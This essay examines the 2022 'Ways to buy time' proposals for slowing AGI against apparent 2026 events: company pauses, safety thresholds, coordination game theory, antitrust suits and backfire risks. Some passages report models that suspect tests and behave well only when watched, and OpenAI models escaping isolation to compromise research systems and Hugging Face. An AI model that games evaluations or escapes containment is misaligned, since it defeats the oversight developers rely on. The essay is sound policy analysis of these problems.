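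METR is probably the best example of time-buying work that changed what whole companies do, and it began with a handful of people. But Barnes had started the project before the 2022 posts appeared. METR's influence supports the method the posts proposed, and is much weaker evidence of what another 90 people could have added.

### Passing the test

John Wentworth objects that safety tests can reward teams for unsafe products, because employees benefit when their product passes. They may be vaguely aware of existential risk, but passing lets the company release the product to more people, and the employees get publicity and perhaps higher pay or a promotion.

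Wentworth thought that in a group of fewer than ten people, everyone would know enough about each other's work to notice when a colleague was building a product just to pass the tests. A larger company could keep its tests secret, reward staff for not releasing a model that fails, or pay people to find new failures, but he thought none of these measures would fully work. Larsen added that the problem gets worse when several companies rely on the same tests, because nobody can follow all their work closely enough to see when someone is gaming the results.

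Larsen replied that tests of ability seem more robust than tests of behaviour. One such test might measure whether a model is capable enough to deceive its trainers, rather than whether it does. His point is plausible because a team can train a model to behave well in the situations a test covers without making the product much worse, but a model made worse at programming or planning would be harder to sell. Larsen conceded that companies would be under the same pressure to pass these tests.

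The main thresholds in OpenAI's policy concern a model's abilities. The drawback of such thresholds is that developers are trying to make their models more able. Every successful company will eventually build a model that crosses a threshold, and a rule that required it to stop for good would end its business. Companies are therefore likely to write rules that let them continue once they have added safeguards, so the delay lasts only as long as the safeguards take to build.

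### Models that suspect a test

By late 2026, models often suspected they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it can pass the test and still be dangerous. Suppose that one model in ten would deceive its users after release, and that a test catches 80% of those models. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being deceptive. Now suppose that the deceptive models recognise the test 96% of the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only about 3% of them, and a model that passes still has a 9.7% chance of being deceptive, so the developer has learned almost nothing. This is the worst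 case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and testers can run many scenarios. But a developer in Magma's position could no longer treat a pass as good evidence that a model was safe to release.

Failures also become less persuasive. If a model lies in a scenario that it has recognised as staged, a sceptic can reply that it was playing along. Researchers can't always tell whether a model suspected anything. They can read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but research by Anthropic and others, cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives.

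Larsen's preference for tests of ability helps only partly, since a model that suspects a test could also perform below its true level. The result still sets a minimum for the model's ability. If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it suspected a test.

### What does crossing a threshold require?

OpenAI's policy has two main levels, High and Critical. Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that in December 2025 the company began to assume each new model could reach High for hacking. OpenAI responded with layers of safeguards and an advisory council of security experts, and kept developing models.

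Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explained that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at this level, and by the time of the September pause customers were already using the model heavily. The threshold therefore delayed the release by a few weeks at most, and OpenAI would have spent some of that time on ordinary preparation anyway.

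Such policies also began as rules about release more than about training. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 applied the company's assessment of the most serious risks to released models and, only in some cases, to models used internally. That changed in August, when OpenAI announced monitoring rules for training. Under these rules, an automated system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to Larsen's story of the junior employee who stops a training run, except that staff now have instructions on when to pause.

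In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

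Each company wrote these rules for itself and can change them. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework when it announced the August pause. A pause also requires someone to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, although METR later thought its models might already have crossed one of its thresholds.

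### What has evidence of danger held back?

Three cases from 2026 show what companies did when they had evidence that a model was dangerous.

| Case | Evidence | What the company held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April | Tests showing a leap in hacking ability | Release to the general public | About two months, until a model of the same class went on general release on 9 June |
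| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its models' attack on Hugging Face, and tests of Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reached the public internet | Training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | Eleven days |

Mythos Preview is the closest case to the Magma story. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders disagreed about how alarming the evidence was. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months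 ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the attack on Hugging Face began during a test of its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then Hugging Face's, which nobody had told them to target. Condon dates OpenAI's first halt to July, after it disclosed the attack.

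The September pause also followed a real event. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but instead reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models, so the pause lasted less than eleven days for most of them.

In these cases, test results were enough on their own to delay a release, but training stopped only after something had gone wrong outside a test's intended limits. Test results contributed in August, when OpenAI kept many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The company cited both the attack and the tests as reasons for slowing down, and outsiders cannot tell whether the tests would have been enough. Larsen and colleagues had wanted researchers to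 produce the evidence before anyone was harmed. An incident is harder to dismiss as artificial than a test result, but an alignment researcher cannot responsibly cause one on purpose.

### Delayed releases and delayed training

Holding back a release does little to postpone AGI. While the public waited for a model like Mythos Preview, the restriction didn't stop Anthropic from using it for its own research or training its successor. The two months were valuable because they gave defenders time to repair their software. That fits the exception Larsen and colleagues made for tests that stop a dangerous release.

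Pausing training, however, does not necessarily delay the next release. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Sam Altman still expected to launch a new model soon and that the August pause would affect later models. Liu also quoted sceptics who pointed out that outsiders cannot tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly.

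The new safeguards may slow OpenAI down more than the pauses did, because a pause ends after a fortnight but monitoring continues for as long as the rules require it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, software progress depends on computing power raised to the power 0.45, so a company that monitored all its research would progress about 8% more slowly and lose about 29 days a year. If it had to monitor only a quarter of its research, it would lose about eight days a year.

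### One company's pause

A two-week delay to AGI would be a great achievement by the standard of the 2022 argument. It would give the 620 technical researchers in Stephen McAleese's 2025 count a total of 24 more researcher-years, at a stage when they have AI assistants. But AGI arrives when the first developer builds it. Unless rivals slow down because they feel less pressure, a pause at one company delays AGI only if that company is ahead, and by no more than its lead. For example, if OpenAI is ten days ahead of its nearest rival, a fourteen-day pause delays AGI by ten days at most.

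OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. Axios reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement with the view of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies. Someone who holds that view has a reason to speed up when a leading company slows down.

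By the end of November, OpenAI was describing its pause as a competitive disadvantage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and it asked its rivals to accept common limits.

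## Can competing developers agree to slow down?

Larsen and colleagues had expected OpenAI's complaint about losing ground, and listed as an objection to their own plan that developers believe they are in a race and so won't slow down. A developer can want the whole field to slow down and still have good reasons not to be the first to do it.

The invented numbers in this table show how much one developer might value each outcome.

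| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for this developer is that both slow down, and the worst is that it slows alone and its rival builds AGI first. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Two developers with these values would both prefer that both slow down, but each will race if it isn't confident enough that the other will slow.

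Extra rivals make agreement harder. If a developer has four rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 66%, which is too low.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and developers can solve it by trusting each other. But some developers may care most about getting far ahead, for the money or the influence. If such a developer assigns a value of 5 instead of 3 to racing while its rival slows, it will race even when certain that the rival will slow. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust is no longer enough, so someone has to penalise racing.

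### What worry and trust can change

The authors thought companies were racing because they feared that a rival would use AI irresponsibly or that the rival's AI would be misaligned. These fears explain why being beaten is worth 0 in the table. If the developer came to see its rival as nearly as careful as itself, being beaten might be worth 1. It would then slow down if the rival was more likely than not to do the same.

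Shared worry about alignment makes racing less attractive. If both numbers in the bottom row fall by one, slowing is worthwhile for a developer that sees only a one-in-three chance that its rival will slow too. But this requires the developer to worry about its own models. If it trusts its own models and expects a catastrophe from its rival's models, it might value being beaten at −2, and would then have to be 80% sure that the rival will slow before doing so itself.

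The authors hoped that joint events would build trust and might lead to concrete agreements. Jimenez and Wasil had recently run a one-day strategy retreat attended by a few people from AI companies. Rohin Shah, replying to *Ways to buy time*, didn't see why such events were better than leaving coordination to the companies' own alignment teams. Shah worked for a developer and wanted less coordination with outsiders because it took time from other work.

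Later events fit Shah's view fairly well, since the companies were talking to one another directly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Could a less careful developer take the lead?

An agreement among the most careful developers may still fail if another developer overtakes them. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. The authors answered it in part with a guess that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of other developers.

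They also argued that measures such as outside audits could spread to new developers, because talented researchers might refuse to work for a company that avoided audits and governments might later require them. Some measures would extend the leaders' lead, for instance by making it harder for new companies to enter the field. They thought most of the danger came from nobody having a solution to alignment, so they would accept some extra risk of the wrong developer winning if it improved the chance of finding a solution.

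A numerical example illustrates that last trade. Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of using a solution if one exists, and a careless developer has a 30% chance. If slowing down gives the careless developer a one-third chance of winning, the overall chance that an existing solution gets used falls from 60% to 50%. To make up for this, the delay has to raise the chance of finding a solution by a fifth, for example from 30% to 36%. If the careless developer is certain to win, the delay has to double the chance of finding a solution.

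The authors admitted that their guess about the lead depended on timelines. If AGI mostly requires scale, a few very large projects will lead, and slowing only the most cautious of them would probably do harm. They wanted strategists to work out how to tell whether OpenAI was about to lose to a less careful company, and whether speeding up might then make sense.

The division into careful leaders and careless followers is less clear in 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race, but its lead over other top companies seems small. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July US officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models shortly before. A given lead also runs out sooner when progress is faster. If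 every developer doubles its speed, a rival six months behind at the old speed can reach the leader's present position in three months.

American developers' lead over China may be larger than their leads over each other. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic has a stake in the question, and an advantage in chips doesn't convert into a fixed number of months. Still, it suggests that American developers could slow down somewhat and stay ahead if they all did so together, but none wants to go first because they compete so closely.

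### Do developers have enough control?

Koen Holtman had a more basic objection to *Ways to buy time*, which was that when a company withholds a model, someone else soon releases an equal one. He thought *Ways to buy time* was wrong to assume that companies had "choke-point power", meaning that they could lower the risk by withholding research or models. Careful and careless people can both use AI, for good or ill, and he didn't want to bet that AGI would be different. He thought outreach to the people who use AI, and to those who might regulate them, was far more important.

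Holtman's objection is strong when it concerns use, since a developer has little control over how people use a model that anyone can download. It is weaker when applied to the pace of research. Groups that learn from the leaders' papers or imitate their models will slow down when the leaders do, but if other groups make progress on their own, the delay will last no longer than the leaders' head start.

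GPT-5.6 supports him in one respect, because OpenAI matched the restricted Anthropic models within months. But OpenAI was also one of the largest companies, and officials made it delay the full release as well. A few developers and a government had some power over who could use the most capable models that summer, though no single company had much.

### What became of the proposed tools?

The simplest tool in *Ways to buy time* was to stop publishing capabilities research. Its example to follow was Conjecture, an alignment start-up with a policy of keeping dangerous ideas secret, partly so that other organisations would commit to doing the same.

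Larsen and colleagues' main example, the 15% speed-up in Google's PaLM, was less convincing. A reader pointed out that PaLM would have been just as fast if Google had never published the PaLM paper. The example therefore works only if Google learned the technique from somebody else, because secrecy slows only the companies that would have copied an idea.

If computing power for training doubles every year, missing a 15% gain sets a company back about ten weeks, or less if it finds the trick itself. Ten weeks is well over the 15 days of delay that a single researcher who switches has to cause, but AGI comes no later if the leader keeps the idea to itself and reaches AGI first anyway. The leader just gets a longer lead, which helps only if it is careful and willing to use that lead for safety.

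Companies did become more secretive, partly for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety. Progress still sped up in the following years.

OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause was more ambitious. OpenAI promised to help a rival that came close to AGI first, but only if the rival was careful and shared OpenAI's values. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In the table's terms, such a promise makes losing less bad. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and in late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic.

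Shared standards have done better. METR recommended responsible scaling policies, which spread from Anthropic to OpenAI within months. Access for outside evaluators spread in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. By November OpenAI had named its own embedded evaluators.

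Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is close to what the 2022 authors predicted about researchers and audits, though it is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence.

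In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. He also thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low, and that its attempt to lead on safety pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence too.

A commenter on the first post suggested that developers sign conditional contracts to spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety. No developer would have to commit any until the others had agreed to do the same. A company could therefore sign safely even if it distrusted its rivals, provided that someone could check how each company used its chips and penalise cheating. The commenter thought the owners of supercomputers might help to enforce the contracts, since they sell computing time and may not care how their customers train AI. A company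 like Google, which trains AI on its own machines, is less likely to be indifferent.

No developer is known to have signed such a contract. OpenAI's monitoring of its own training slows only OpenAI. If every leading developer accepted the same slowdown on all its research, their relative positions would stay the same, and AGI would come about a month later for every year the arrangement lasted.

### Is it legal to agree?

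Mau, the commenter who wanted to save time for the end, warned in 2022 that antitrust law might prevent companies from coordinating on safety, especially in ambitious ways. Mau suggested changing the law or how the authorities enforce it, or working through a standard-setting organisation, where coordination is more often acceptable. Such an organisation could set rules on which training runs companies shouldn't start and when they should stop one, even before anyone had a reliable safety method.

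This became a practical problem in September 2026. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and said the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman then said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

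Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies. They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Stan reports that they want triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Their complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

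The complaint gives only one side's argument, and the plaintiffs may lose. But the suit shows that developers take on legal risk if they agree to slow down together, which is the outcome they prefer. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement for anyone to challenge, but every developer fears slowing down alone. The public statements that might help rivals trust one another are also the plaintiffs' main evidence.

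Lawyers disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this, and one position it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety. That position is more reassuring for companies that share test results than for those that agree on how fast to improve their products.

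### A public request for help

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies, described the same trap well before the lawsuit. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 1,134 people had signed it when it appeared on 28 July, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The published list later reached 1,171 names and includes Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

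The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. They added that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

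They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called the situation a deadly race and wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Two companies may each want to slow down without knowing that the other does, and public signatures can reveal this. Schulman also hoped that the companies would start designing mechanisms for coordinating before the government got involved.

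But signing the statement requires little of a developer. A developer in an assurance game would sign because it wants everyone to slow down. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would sign too, because it does better when everyone slows down than when everyone races, even if it would cheat on an unenforced agreement. The statement is good evidence that competition keeps insiders from acting alone, but it doesn't show whether trust would be enough to change that.

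### Speed limits on AI development

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Evaluators are useful whichever game the developers are playing, because they let each company check whether the others have kept their promises.

His reasons resemble the 2022 case for end time. He thinks slowing AI in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the models available then, and he compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a delay soon after the 2022 posts would have been worth much less than the break-even arithmetic implies, though building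 evaluations and agreements for later use would still have been worthwhile.

In November Amodei outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Under that limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

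The wait sets a company back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would double their speed, a 14-day wait sets them back one week, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets them back about 30 to 45 days. This delay recurs with each much stronger model. A rule that applied to every leading developer could therefore delay AGI by months over several generations, while Anthropic's voluntary version delays it by days at most.

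By the end of November OpenAI was also asking its rivals to accept common limits. The 2022 posts barely discussed what such limits should measure. Even companies that trust one another need to choose a quantity to limit, and a poor choice would slow one kind of progress while other kinds continued. But the heads of competing companies were now discussing in public how to slow down, which is encouraging for the 2022 argument.

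### Safety measure or moat?

Critics suspected another motive. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. The companies' request for legal protection drew the same suspicion:

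- The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which described the exemption they sought as broad.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported.
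- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

Anthropic does have something to gain from a slowdown. Karpf pointed out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while ahead of its competitors, and a slowdown that applies equally to all developers tends to preserve the leader's position. But some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

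The suspicion is also a problem for the 2022 plan. Larsen and colleagues welcomed measures that made it harder for new companies to enter the field, because these protected the careful leaders from careless rivals. An antitrust regulator sees the same measures as a way for established companies to shut out competitors. A rule can do both, so even sincere developers will struggle to persuade a regulator that it is only about safety.

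### Worried, and still racing

The 2022 authors expected developers to slow down once they were worried and had feasible steps to take. By late 2026 many insiders were publicly worried, including the heads of several companies. Companies took some steps alone, such as OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's 14-day wait, but for anything longer they asked for government involvement, outside evaluators or their rivals' agreement. One company could not feasibly slow down for months, however worried its staff were. The authors recognized that trust between companies mattered, but they expected worry and joint events to create much of it, and gave little thought to who would enforce an agreement.

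There is also no good evidence that outreach produced the worry. Nolan linked the July statement to the attack that OpenAI's models had just made on Hugging Face, and Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of that attack and the recent acceleration of AI. Amodei has been concerned about AI's risks since at least 2016, long before anyone proposed moving alignment researchers into outreach. Years of argument may have prepared people to take the attack seriously, but several signatories who explained why they signed wrote about the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI's capabilities, wrote that the recent pace had still shocked him.

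## Could the work backfire?

The arithmetic has so far counted a failed attempt to buy time as worth nothing, so the only loss is the research somebody gave up to make it. In his reply to Larsen and colleagues, Oliver Habryka argued that many attempts would do worse than nothing. He called the reply a quick rant and warned that he had probably put some opinions too strongly, but it describes six separate ways to do harm:

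- A community organised around political action loses its judgement. Habryka thought young people in particular should not spend their first years in the field convincing others.
- Campaigners feel tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain influence, which drives honest people away and muddles the meaning of terms such as "alignment".
- People who hear how powerful AGI will be may decide to help build it, so that they have a say in its use.
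- A vague public concern about safety leads to quarrels over who should control AI, and to bad rules.
- Talented people who join AI companies to gain influence mostly speed up the companies' work.
- Researchers reshape the arguments to fit machine-learning papers, and readers come away confused. Some conclude, for example, that human feedback is enough to teach a model people's values.

Habryka thought people could overcome all these problems, and that many in the community had done so. He counted time-buying work among the best options for his own career. His alternative chart of payoff by talent allowed for some people around the 70th percentile to do more of it, but the thought of a community of 10,000 people all trying it terrified him. He expected most attempts to make things worse, especially those by people who were not among the best thinkers about AI and had not developed a detailed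 understanding of the problem. Another reader agreed that the original chart badly understated the harm poor work could do.

### Can campaigning spoil a community's judgement?

Delay is attractive because its benefit is multiplied across all researchers, but this kind of harm is multiplied in the same way. If worse judgement makes all 240 researchers 1% less productive for ten years, the field loses 24 researcher-years. It would take a 36-day delay to make up for that, more than twice the 15 days a single switcher needs to buy.

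One LessWrong reader asked Habryka why people shouldn't sacrifice a little honesty to win political power while the world is at stake, and go back to being honest afterwards. Habryka answered that people who care slightly less about clear thinking will go on to give up more of it, with no natural place to stop. He also thought that a community with billions of dollars and thousands of bright young people would attract outsiders who wanted to redirect both, and would need good judgement to resist them. He thought alignment research needed good judgement too, because he had seen many smart people drift into capabilities research and find reasons to justify it.

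Recent research on messages suggests that campaigners could be tempted to emphasise nearby harms over catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the most persuasive case for safety guardrails started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and left catastrophe until last.

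A campaigner who worries about jobs can honestly start with jobs, but a group that mainly fears extinction now has a reason to spend most of its time talking about other issues. This can affect the group's thinking even if nobody lies, because its members will spend their days on arguments they chose for their appeal.

The authors expected the complaint that persuading people of particular claims was not "truth-seeky". They replied that most machine-learning researchers had not seriously engaged with several well-supported claims, such as the claim that a system can learn an unintended goal. They also hoped that critics at the companies would show the alignment community where it was wrong. This could happen in the long individual conversations they recommended, if the alignment researcher is willing to lose the argument, but it is much less likely in a campaign that tests its messages on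 focus groups.

### Could outreach spread false beliefs?

Rohin Shah's reply to *Ways to buy time* raised a similar worry about the audience for outreach. He thought only about 50 people could make a sound case for alignment work, so he expected large-scale outreach to rely mostly on unsound arguments. At best, he thought, a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" would happen to slow AI down, but he guessed that the overall effect would be harmful.

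Shah also expected people to take AI risk much more seriously anyway, as AI became more impressive. He often saw his job as adding some good beliefs to the many that would spread as this happened. If he was right that concern would grow anyway, extra outreach adds little by raising it, and its value depends mainly on its accuracy. He also had doubts about published criticism of alignment methods, because machine-learning researchers who noticed it might conclude that alignment people disagreed too much to be worth listening to.

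In January 2024 a commenter gave Shah some credit for his prediction. As far as the commenter could tell, educated left-leaning people online now thought the danger of extinction was hype that technology companies were using to shape regulation. That is one person's impression, but the companies faced the same suspicion when they asked for an antitrust exemption in 2026.

In a small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, partly by raising counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered the same survey questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction,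 or a similarly severe loss of human power, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People who knew only a little also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Shah might find it less reassuring, because after about an hour the people who knew least had become both more worried and more certain. The survey had no question about what they thought the danger was, so its results don't show whether they had understood the argument. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone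 Dies*, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study.

Campaigners now reach far more people than a lecture can. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and that an episode of a popular science show sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.8 million. Most viewers will never get to raise an objection with someone who can answer it.

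### Does alarm create new AI companies?

The most serious example of backfiring is OpenAI, which John Wentworth raised in his discussion with Larsen. He said Elon Musk was one of the first prominent people to be convinced that AI was an existential risk. According to Wentworth, Musk decided that the problem was too little access to AGI and funded a company that would share its models openly. Wentworth said it was not uncommon to think that founding OpenAI had done more harm than all the alignment community's other outreach had done good.

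*The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) puts Musk's early contributions to OpenAI at about $38 million. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, so he has now helped start two AI developers.

The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that Musk backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI. He said this sped up the race instead, partly because some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic. Musk is not a neutral source, since he competes with OpenAI and sued it, though a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. His account also gives his motive as fear of Google's dominance rather than fear of AGI escaping human control, and someone could have wanted a rival to Google without ever hearing an alignment argument.

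To Vima reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over concerns about safety, but also after struggles over power and credit. Their new company seems to have made OpenAI move faster. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. According to the version in Daily Sabah, four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman immediately told staff to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

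This is good evidence that one safety-minded company can make another move faster. It doesn't show how much later ChatGPT would otherwise have appeared, or how much its release has hastened AGI. Nobody can observe a world without OpenAI, in which its researchers might have done similar work at Google.

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic set safety research back could depend on what their safety researchers would otherwise have done. In 2022 the two companies employed about 35 of the 300 technical safety researchers. Suppose the companies brought AGI forward from ten years away to nine. If none of those 35 people would otherwise have worked on safety, the field gets 2,700 researcher-years (300 people for nine years) instead of 2,650 (265 people for ten), so the extra researchers roughly make up for the lost year. If all 35 would have done the same work elsewhere, the field loses 300 researcher-years.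 The second case is probably closer to the truth, since most of them cared enough about safety to make it their job.

The Musk case shows how unequal the consequences of persuasion can be. If his alarm brought AGI forward by a year, 24 people would each have to delay it by 15 days to cancel the effect. Very few people can found a major AI company, so this risk is small in a conversation with an ordinary engineer but large in one with a billionaire.

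Larsen agreed that convincing people about existential risk could do harm as well as good. He preferred to talk to people at companies already heading for AGI, which avoids most of this danger because those companies have already joined the race. He also hoped that the major developers would eventually merge into one project. He thought a merger might bring forward the date when people could build AGI but would postpone the date when they actually did.

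Habryka's point about placing talent inside companies is harder to test. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. The effect on AGI depends on what those people did there. Shah pointed out that the warning about such jobs in *Ways to buy time* cited an article about capabilities roles, and he guessed that most of the experts in that article would be happy to see people join safety teams. Nobody seems to have measured how many people take up capabilities research because of a warning about AI.

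### Does wider concern lead to worse decisions?

Habryka compared AI safety to environmentalism. He argued that environmentalists wanted a cleaner world but became the main reason for the pushback against nuclear power, and that heavy regulation of reactor design did not make reactors safer. He expected something similar from a law requiring transparent AI. He thought the people writing it would not understand the problem, so companies would meet the letter of the law while their systems became harder to understand.

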